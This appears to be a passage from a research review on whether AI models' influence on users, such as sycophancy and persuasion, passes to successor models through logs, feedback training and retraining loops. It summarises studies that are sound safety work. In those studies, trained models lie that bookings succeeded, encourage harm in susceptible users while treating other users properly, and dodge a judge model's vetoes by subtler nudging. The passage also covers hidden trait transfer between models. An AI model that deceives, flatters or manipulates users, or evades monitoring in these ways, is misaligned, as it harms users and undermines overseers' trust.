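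A small study suggests that some of this sameness may persist. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students who did creative tasks for a week. About half of them used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and everyone worked unaided on the first and last days. ChatGPT users had more original and useful ideas while they had access to it, but the advantage disappeared on the seventh day. A month later, all the students listed unusual uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users' ideas were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 in the other group (1 would mean identical in meaning). The groups had been almost equal at the start. The study had only about 30 people in each group and a single task at follow-up, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

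*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) came closest to testing a loop. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it chose "sad" for 65% of new sets. Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. The share of sets they judged "sad" rose from 49.9% beforehand to 56.3% while they worked with the network, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. They gave each answer before seeing the network's, so they must have learned its bias rather than copied it case by case. When people learned from other people's judgements instead, the bias did not grow.

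The network exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt, but when they used random labels with the same tilt, it chose "sad" every time. A program that must give a single best guess, and can learn nothing useful from the pictures, does best by always giving the more common answer. A language model that sampled its answers in proportion to the frequencies it had learned would choose "sad" about 53% of the time. So how much the bias grows depends partly on how the model turns what it has learned into answers.

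Participants also picked up a bias from a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. After viewing its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The rate did not rise in a control group. People who worked with an accurate algorithm on a different task became more accurate themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had followed a biased AI in a simulated medical task went on to make the same errors without its help.

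Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the changes lasted. They trained a network on data from people and measured its effect on other people, but they never trained a second network on data from the people the first had influenced, which is the step inheritance requires.

### A search for bends in WildChat

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) looked for that second kind of loop in real conversations. They suspected that models learn users' beliefs, reinforce them and then learn them again, so that ideas become less varied with each new version. They also proved a theorem about when such a loop traps a community in a false belief. They analyzed 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over about a year, during which the site switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 several times.

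The team used a language model to extract more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broader groups nearer the root. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest group that contained both members of each pair. The larger these groups are, the more varied the messages. With T for the number of concepts in the whole tree and G for the number in the smallest shared group, the measure is

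D = 1 − log(average of T / G) / log T

D equals 1 if every pair of concepts is unrelated and 0 if all concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair fell within a group of a thousand, D would be 0.5. The main analysis used only "value-laden" concepts, those about morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team then looked for a sudden change in the slope of the trend at the three version switches for which they had enough data. On the main measure, the slope decreased at all three. Other measures gave less consistent results for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where most of the changes in slope were not statistically significant and one was an increase.

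A change in who was using the site could cause bends like these, so Qiu and colleagues also tracked the most active 1% of users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six estimates suggested that diversity fell after version updates, but only two were significant, and neither was for the main measure. They call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

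Even a clear bend in the trend when a new version is released would not show inheritance. If the developer changed the safety training so that the new version answers moral questions more briefly, users might ask fewer follow-up questions, and the range of moral ideas in their messages would narrow from the day of release. The new version would have caused that narrowing without any influence from the old version's logs.

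The inference also depends on newer versions having learned from newer user data. OpenAI has not said which logs went into these versions. WildChat's users reached the models through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's current policy excludes API data from training by default. Qiu and colleagues reply that this would not matter if WildChat's users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show what the models were trained on. The measure also captures only how varied the ideas are, not which ideas they are. If users had passed on the old version's influence, conversations with the new version should move towards whatever the old one encouraged, but a fall in diversity could be a move in any direction.

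### Training a model on its predecessors' successes

Researchers can observe the training directly if they do it themselves. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, imitated a series of releases using Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and three kinds of planning puzzle. One was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They worked as follows:

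1. The current model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind, writing out its reasoning and a plan for each.
2. A program checked the plans and discarded the attempts that failed.
3. The team pooled the successes with those of all earlier generations, keeping only the shortest plan for each puzzle.
4. They fine-tuned the current model on this collection to produce the next generation.

After five generations, the model solved 196% more puzzles in two of the domains and 401% more in the third. The team tested each generation on the same puzzles it had practised on, so part of the gain may come from remembering plans that an earlier generation had found by luck. But later generations also found much longer plans. In a block-stacking puzzle, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while many of the fifth generation's had up to 35.

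Corrêa and colleagues prove that this filtering amounts to reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, each attempt y at a puzzle x changes the model in proportion to

r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make that attempt more likely. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the failures drop out. What remains is the update from fine-tuning on the successes alone. (Attempts by earlier generations need an additional weight, because a different policy produced them.) So whoever decides which outputs enter the next training set is in effect setting a reward, even if nobody ever writes one down.

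The checking program stands in for users who keep a chatbot's good answers and discard the bad ones. Corrêa and colleagues warn that if the real filter is biased, the bias could accumulate over the generations. Their experiment shows that a model can pass something on through text selected from its own output. But the program applied the same rules to every generation, so the experiment had no equivalent of preference drift and could not test what happens when the models affect the filter.

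### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Unlike the planning skill, which was visible in the text that carried it, some traits can pass from one model to another through text in which a reader would find no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

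Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Adding a particular pattern to a model's internal activity can make it express a love of cats and also slightly change which numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers can do so partly by learning the pattern, which also gives it this preference. The pattern affects numbers differently in another model, so copying the numbers transfers less of the preference.

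Later work has found weaker transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students from small open models, mostly with 160 million parameters. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every comparable student without a biased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
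|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Experiments with larger models fit this pattern. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under instructions to love cats. A student from the same model, trained on those sequences, then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences did so in a few per cent, up from none.

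Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended heavily on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student with a hidden preference for wolves named them in about 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) matched the one in training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt. Tang and colleagues got transfer after training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. Still, an effect that varies this much with the settings is hard to predict for a commercial model whose training is secret.

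Lists of numbers are also very different from chat logs. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used more similar data, a teacher model's answers to everyday instructions. The teacher had learned to count letters in words. In one setup, training on those answers improved the letter counting of a student from the same base model by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different base model reached 9.5%, practically the same as its control, although it could learn the skill when taught directly. Other researchers, whose work Tang and colleagues summarise, have passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, so a new base model offers some protection but no guarantee.

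A developer who builds a successor on the same base model and trains it to imitate logged replies therefore runs the greatest risk of passing on the old model's unwanted traits. Deleting the replies that openly show a trait might not stop the successor from acquiring it. It is unclear how much this matters for traits that no one planted. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that naturally arising biases may transfer differently from the deliberately induced preferences in these experiments.

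### The chain as a whole

Together, these experiments make it quite believable that a predecessor that nudges people could pass the habit to its successor through its logged text, and that the successor could then nudge people in the same way. This would be one route to inherited influence, even if no user had changed by the time the logs were collected. However, the experiments that trained successors were separate from those that studied people, and none tested a successor's effect on people.

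The evidence for the route through preference drift is weaker. None of these studies traces it from a predecessor's users to its successor's users. Only WildChat looks for it in real use, and it cannot show what data the newer versions were trained on.

Velez and colleagues collected much of the data needed to test this. Their hidden-persuasion group produced 92,308 conversations, and their randomised comparison group used the same chatbot without the persuasion instructions. Someone could train one model on each group's conversations and compare how the two models treat new users. The effect on opinion was only 0.034 standard deviations, so any difference between the models would probably come from the chatbot's own remarks about basic income, and hardly at all from the users it had persuaded.

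## Does training on user feedback reward a model for influencing users?

A response can win approval by being better or by changing the person who judges it. A developer who trains on users' ratings rewards both equally, because a thumbs up doesn't show which one led to it.

Whether training rewards a model for influencing users depends largely on which replies get credit for later approval. For example, users might like 52% of a chatbot's candid answers and 50% of its flattering ones, but each flattering answer might make its reader one percentage point more likely to approve of each of the next ten replies. A hundred candid answers would then earn two more likes than a hundred flattering ones if the developer scored each reply only by its own rating, but eight fewer if the score also included the ratings of the next ten replies.

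### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before chatbots were widely used. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its readers, but also by driving away the unpredictable ones or making the rest more predictable. Driving readers away resembles a chatbot's effect on the prompts it receives, and changing readers' interests is a form of preference drift. Such shifts can be desirable, as when drivers heed a collision alarm and avoid the crash it predicted.

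In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause a shift is "present" if causing it would improve the system's score. It is "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive didn't exist, and "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training. An engineer can reveal a hidden incentive by changing the training algorithm, even if the score stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues showed this with two small tests. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its penalty is the square of each error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected penalty in the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. It can therefore make the next round easier by accepting an extra penalty of about 0.25 now.

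In the other test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward and takes a full point off the next one. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should always defect. If it learns to cooperate, later rewards must have affected its training.

Simple gradient-based training passed both tests, but failures appeared when the researchers added population-based training. This outer loop trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with duplicates of the best-scoring fifth. Each copy still learned only from its current score, but copies that happened to give up current reward for later reward did better over time, so the outer loop duplicated them. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

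Some failures occurred even when replacement followed every round, which left no period longer than one round to optimise over. The likely cause is that a program that cooperates in this round probably cooperated in the last one too, so cooperation tends to appear alongside good rewards and looks better than it is. Q-learning, another standard method, made this mistake in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop, although only from specially chosen starting conditions.

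The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among separate copies of the environment. A learner that acts to increase later rewards has moved to another copy by the time they arrive, so a different learner receives them. Swapping brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, though small populations with constant replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In a simulated news service, each recommendation increased readers' interest in its topic and affected how often they came back. Population-based training improved accuracy faster there, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Swapping had no clear effect on that drift. Krueger and colleagues think swapping doesn't suit this setting because the separate audiences' interests diverged, so the best recommendations for one were no longer the best for another.

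A chatbot developer could try something similar by moving users among several versions during a trial, so that no version benefits much from its own influence. This could fail as it did in the news simulation, because chatbot users' histories would also diverge. Rotation also wouldn't help if all the versions influenced users in the same way, perhaps because they had learned to do so from the same predecessor's logs.

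### Incentive or selection?

Training gives little reward for slow influence on users if the developer retrains in batches and scores each reply only by its own rating. If a reply makes someone more approving next month, the extra approval is credited to next month's replies rather than to the reply that caused it.

The incentive appears when the reward covers enough time for the influence to pay off. A model rewarded for bringing users back next week gains from anything it does today that makes them return. The incentive also appears when a company chooses between versions after people have used them for a while. In Meta's week-long trials of its character models, a version that made users more eager to chat during the week would have scored better and been more likely to stay in service. The product team then acts as the outer loop, though a weak one, since Meta described only 15 versions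 and the failures in Krueger's tests occurred mostly with much larger populations.

Pooling logs from different versions can have a similar effect. If each user stays with one version for months, a version that makes people easier to please will collect better ratings on all its replies. A successor trained on the pooled logs will then favour that version's style, even if the developer scores each reply only by its own rating.

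Even without these incentives, training can select behaviour that happens to influence people. Suppose users in the earlier example like 54% of the flattering answers rather than 50%. Training on individual ratings will then favour flattery for its immediate appeal, and the change in users' tastes will be a side effect. Krueger and colleagues similarly argue that hiding an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prevent the behaviour. An incentive favours any influence that eventually increases reward, including kinds that users dislike at the time, whereas selection by immediate approval favours only influence that comes with something they already like.

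Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong this selection is in an idealised version of RLHF. If π_ref is the model before training and R is the reward, the trained model is

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(λR(x, y)) / Z

Here λ sets how hard training pursues reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Let g be 1 for responses that show some behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 for all others. The change in how often the behaviour occurs is then

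P_new(g = 1) − P_ref(g = 1) = Cov(g, e^(λR)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the old model's responses. Suppose the old model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, every agreeing response has a reward of 1, every correction has a reward of 0, and λ is 1. The new model will agree about 40% of the time. The formula contains no term for what agreement does to the user.

Gentle training increases agreement if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrections. More aggressive training can increase it even when corrections have the higher average, if a few agreeing responses have extremely high rewards. Training cannot increase a behaviour that the old model never shows, so the outcome depends on the old model as well as the reward. In experiments across several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that training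 shifted behaviour accordingly.

It is less clear whether people reward unwarranted agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines three datasets of human choices between responses. It measures the percentage-point difference between how often people preferred the more agreeable response and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

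| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. This counts against the simple view that people teach models to flatter them. But the largest figure in the table comes from the real users, on the kind of claim where agreement does harm. The datasets also differ in their examples and instructions, so the contrast may not be due to who judged the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded for agreeing with many valid claims could learn to agree in general, including with invalid ones.

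### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to maximise thumbs up from users played by another language model. There were four tasks:

- **Therapy:** A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or drugs, and approves of encouragement to give in.
- **Booking:** The assistant tries to book something, such as a flight or a hotel room, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
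- **Advice:** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful. If the user goes ahead, the simulated experience is pleasant, which can improve the ratings of later replies.
- **Politics:** A user asks a question that hints at a political view and approves of agreement.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 openings for these conversations, most of which then ran for only one or two replies. Each round of training went as follows:

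1. The current model talked to a fresh sample of simulated users.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did this in the advice task, where the smaller model was unrealistic.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. The team updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad and does not need pairs. The updated model began the next round.

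This is a small version of the chain from predecessor to successor.

The model being trained was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training left it with few serious faults at the start. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs, steal or commit violence in the therapy task. In the booking task, it lied that reservations had gone through or tried to talk people out of their trips. In the advice task, it left out the dangers of harmful choices, and in the politics task it agreed with even extreme views. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, fine-tuning only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly.

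These behaviours influence users in different senses. The therapy and politics models catered to wishes users already had, while the booking model exploited what users couldn't see. Only the advice task clearly rewarded the model for changing what someone did, because the consequences of the user's actions affected ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call all of this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence about selection but much weaker evidence about an incentive to cause preference drift.

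### A susceptible minority

Many people would give a low rating to a therapist who encouraged them to gamble. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations, in which only some users approved of harmful encouragement. The model saw notes on each user's character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

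The model could also identify susceptible users from cues less obvious than the label "gullible". In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the only other difference between the groups was whether they liked red or blue. The model learned this distinction even faster. When both groups began with identical messages, the model had to use their replies to distinguish them. It then behaved harmfully with 75% of the susceptible users and, by mistake, with 20% of the others.

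Chatbots that remember their users have many such cues, which can affect a model's answers even without training on feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before questions to 14 models and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points.

Williams and colleagues then tested their trained models on two standard measures of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Many scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour, and even if it did, averaging over all users would hide the effect.

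To try to prevent the behaviour, the team mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy task. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

The other approach was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale and a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no variant was clearly the best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about reservations and instead nudged users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. This happened even though the judge was shown the tool's errors and told that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy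 and politics tasks, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before answering. With susceptible users, the model almost always used this reasoning to justify its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers, but it suggests that reading a model's stated reasons would be a poor safeguard against such advice.

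Simulated users cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour or how often a commercial model would learn it. The researchers decided in advance what the users would approve of, and they made the booking tool fail every time. Real users rate few replies, and not necessarily the ones they feel most strongly about. Nothing happened to the simulated users between conversations, so they could not develop a taste over months, regret a decision later or stop using the product. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no significant extra harm, so it remains unclear what a model trained with a better method would learn from longer relationships.

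Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation only had to show what could happen in plausible settings. An experiment that repeatedly trained models on vulnerable people would be expensive and probably unethical. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators about whether answers were correct.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw because the model pleased users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

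Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations showed no general problem with the new model. In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly assigned users, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

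The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an "early assessment" and said that each change may have contributed. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode is good evidence that a company can train and select a model on approval and get one it doesn't want, but it cannot show how much the user ratings contributed.

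The A/B tests don't show preference drift either, because they would have looked the same if people had liked the flattery from the first day. They did add a second round of selection for user approval after training. Meta's experiment, which used heart emojis as a reward, had the same weakness, since its measure of success was also what training had increased.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret, but it also extends the period over which influence can be rewarded. If a chatbot gradually lowers someone's standards or makes them dependent on it, their satisfaction may rise and stay high. A longer-term measure could therefore reward the model for influencing users in these ways,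 an incentive that scoring each reply separately had kept hidden.

### What people approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for this tension between approval and users' interests in real use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, without researchers reading them, for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a model might confirm a user's suspicion that their family is spying on them, declare their partner "toxic", or write all of their romantic messages.

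Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When beliefs were at risk, the model usually validated what the user already thought and rarely invented falsehoods.

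The team also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

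Approval was well below average where users had visibly made value judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their own values. This is partly an artifact of the measure, because such conflicts were usually identified by the user expressing regret. Where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, approval was still above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Training on these ratings would discourage influence that users regret before they rate the conversation, but could reward influence that they never notice.

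The ratings don't show that distortion causes approval. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who go to Claude for reassurance may give higher ratings whatever it says.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion increased over the period, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took several months, and a change of model alone would have produced a more sudden jump. The shift toward riskier subjects cannot fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users may have become more willing to share their troubles, or that a different mix of people was leaving ratings. As models improve, people also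 have fewer plain failures to complain about, which would make the remaining ratings look more personal. Inherited influence could produce a similar trend, but these data cannot separate it from the other explanations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model of the kind used to train Claude would favour responses that supported distortion. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to invite such responses and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each, and a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best from samples of increasing size. If the reward model had favoured responses that supported distortion, they would have become more common among its picks as the samples grew, but their share neither rose nor fell substantially.

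This is somewhat reassuring, because the approval in the raw ratings did not become a strong preference in a reward model trained on broader criteria. That fits OpenAI's account of a primary reward that had restrained sycophancy. But the prompts were artificial, and the classifier sometimes labelled near-identical responses differently. A neutral reward would also not correct the behaviour, since by Shapira and colleagues' formula, training leaves a behaviour unrelated to reward as common as it was in the starting model. If the starting model picked up the behaviour from its predecessor's logs, the successor will keep it.

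## Over many rounds of retraining, does influence grow, persist or fade?

An old model's influence fades if every round of training gives enough weight to information that earlier models have not affected. If there is too little of this information, the influence can last indefinitely, and it can grow if users' tastes shift towards what the models produce. These conclusions come mainly from mathematical models and small experiments, none of which measures the relevant quantities for a commercial chatbot.

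Much of the mathematics comes from performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they later face. A traffic app that recommends a clear road, for example, may fill it with cars. Perdomo and colleagues, who set out the theory in 2020, call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has influenced gives the same model back. Early results guaranteed that repeated retraining would settle on a stable model, but only when the model's effect on the data was small. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that it can also settle when the effect is large.

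### A signal that models cannot change

Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The average watch time for video x is then

α f*(x) + β f_t(x)

where f*(x) is the video's quality, f_t(x) is the current model's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects. For a chatbot, f_t(x) could be the approval that a reward model predicts for some kind of reply, and f*(x) the approval that people would give if no chatbot had influenced them.

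The platform now trains a new model on the watch times. Write m for the average watch time of a given video. The new prediction, a, should be close to m, but the platform may also penalise large predictions, with a strength δ. It therefore minimises

(a − m)² + δa²

The derivative is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m / (1 + δ). Substituting the formula for m gives the rule that links each model to the next:

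f_{t+1} = (α f* + β f_t) / (1 + δ)

This rule leaves a model unchanged only if the model equals α f* / (1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the current model's distance from that point by β / (1 + δ), so the distance shrinks if β is less than 1 + δ and grows if β is greater.

| α | β | δ | Deviation left after one round | After ten rounds | Where the predictions end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 90% | 35% | f* |
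| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 110% | 259% | They grow without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 73% | 4% | A quarter of f* |

In the top row, the model's own effect has nine times the weight of quality, yet quality eventually determines the predictions because it contributes again in every round, while the first model's contribution is multiplied by 0.9 each time. In the bottom row, the penalty restores stability but shrinks every prediction to a quarter of what it should be. The videos are still ranked correctly, which is enough for a platform that only needs to decide what to show first.

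The same arithmetic applies to inherited influence. If two chains of models start from different predecessors and are retrained in the same way, the difference between them is multiplied by β / (1 + δ) in each round, so it fades or grows under the same conditions. The rule also covers yes-or-no reactions such as thumbs up, if the two effects add up in the log-odds of approval.

The penalty in RLHF usually pulls the new model towards a reference model, whereas Hardt's pulls it towards zero. If the developer uses the predecessor as that reference, the rule becomes

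f_{t+1} = (α f* + (β + δ) f_t) / (1 + δ)

With α at 0.1, β at 0.9 and δ at 0.5, half of the initial deviation remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% without the penalty. Such a penalty makes each update smaller, but it also prolongs the predecessor's influence. A penalty that pulls towards a fixed model from before any deployment would not prolong that influence.

A chain that forgets its first model can still reach a distorted end point if β differs between items, as Hardt allows. Suppose candid and flattering replies have the same independent appeal, 0.1, but β is 0.9 for flattery and 0.5 for candour, because flattery builds a taste for itself faster than candour does. With no penalty, predicted approval settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 for flattery and 0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for candour. Every chain reaches these values, whichever model it started from. Inherited influence, as defined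 earlier, has then fallen to zero, but the process of deploying and retraining keeps producing the bias.

### Replacing old data or keeping them

Hardt also applies the idea to language models that train on a mixture of human and model-written text. Let P* be the distribution of the human text and P_t that of the current model's output. If λ is the share of training text that comes from the current model, a perfect learner becomes

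P_{t+1} = (1 − λ) P* + λ P_t

The difference from P* is multiplied by λ each time. With 80% model-written text, 11% of the original difference remains after ten rounds.

This assumes that the developer discards the previous round's data, which developers rarely do. If they keep everything, the current model already matches the whole pool. Adding more of its output changes nothing, and only the new human text moves the next model. But the pool keeps growing, so a batch of the same size moves it less and less. If each round adds r units of human text and g units of model-written text, the remaining difference after t rounds falls roughly in proportion to

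t^(−r / (r + g))

Suppose again that 80% of each new batch is model-written, and that the initial pool was the size of one batch. After ten rounds, 66% of the original difference remains, and after a hundred rounds, 43% does. If the developer had replaced the data each round, the difference would have practically disappeared after a hundred rounds. Anthropic's policy of keeping consenting users' data for five years would fall between keeping all data and replacing it each round, if Anthropic trained on all the retained data every time.

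Hardt proves that the influence disappears completely, even if the human share varies between rounds, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If instead the share is 20% in the first round and halves each time, the sum never exceeds 40%, and about 65% of the original difference remains permanently. A developer that adds some fresh independent text every round could therefore still retain a permanent trace of an early model if its supply of that text grows more slowly than its logs.

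A perfect learner trained without any human text would copy itself. Real models learn from finite samples, so an unusual phrase or idea may be missing from one round's data and never come back. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that repeated training on generated text can degrade a model in this way, an effect called model collapse. Later work found that adding or keeping real data can prevent it. Collapse is a loss of variety and quality in a model's output, and it can happen without any effect on users.

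### Why choosing the likeliest answer amplifies a bias

So far, each model has reproduced the mixture it was trained on. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, ask what happens when it doesn't. In their setting, the training set grows in each round by m examples that people have labelled and k that the latest model has labelled. They track a bias, such as how often a model labels the people in photos as women. The calibration error, c, is the most by which the bias in a model's output can differ from the bias in its training data. If c does not increase as the dataset grows, the bias can never move further from its original level than

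((m + k) / m) × c

The limit is five times the calibration error if people label a fifth of the new examples, and twice the error if they label half.

The formula is easiest to understand when each round's data replace the previous round's. In that case, each model adds at most c to the bias and passes on a share s = k / (m + k) of the bias it inherited. The total bias is then at most c × (1 + s + s² + ...), which equals c / (1 − s), or ((m + k) / m) × c.

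The size of c depends on how the model chooses its answers. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, with nothing in the photos to show which is which. A classifier that always gives the likeliest answer will label them all nurses. If its labels make up 80% of the next training set, the share labeled "nurse" there rises from 67% to 93%. A classifier that samples its answers in the proportions it has learned will say "nurse" two thirds of the time, so the share stays at 67%. The network that Glickman and Sharot trained on random labels also chose the likeliest answer, so a 3-point tilt toward one label in its training data led it to give that label every time.

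However, sampling is right for only 56% of the photos, while always answering "nurse" is right for 67%. A developer who judges models by their accuracy will therefore prefer the model that always answers "nurse", which amplifies the bias.

Taori and Hashimoto found the same pattern in experiments with real models. In one experiment, models described what people in photos were doing. For activities where about 70% of the people were labelled as women, the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share was 97%, and it reached 95% even when models supplied only half. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions became more male.

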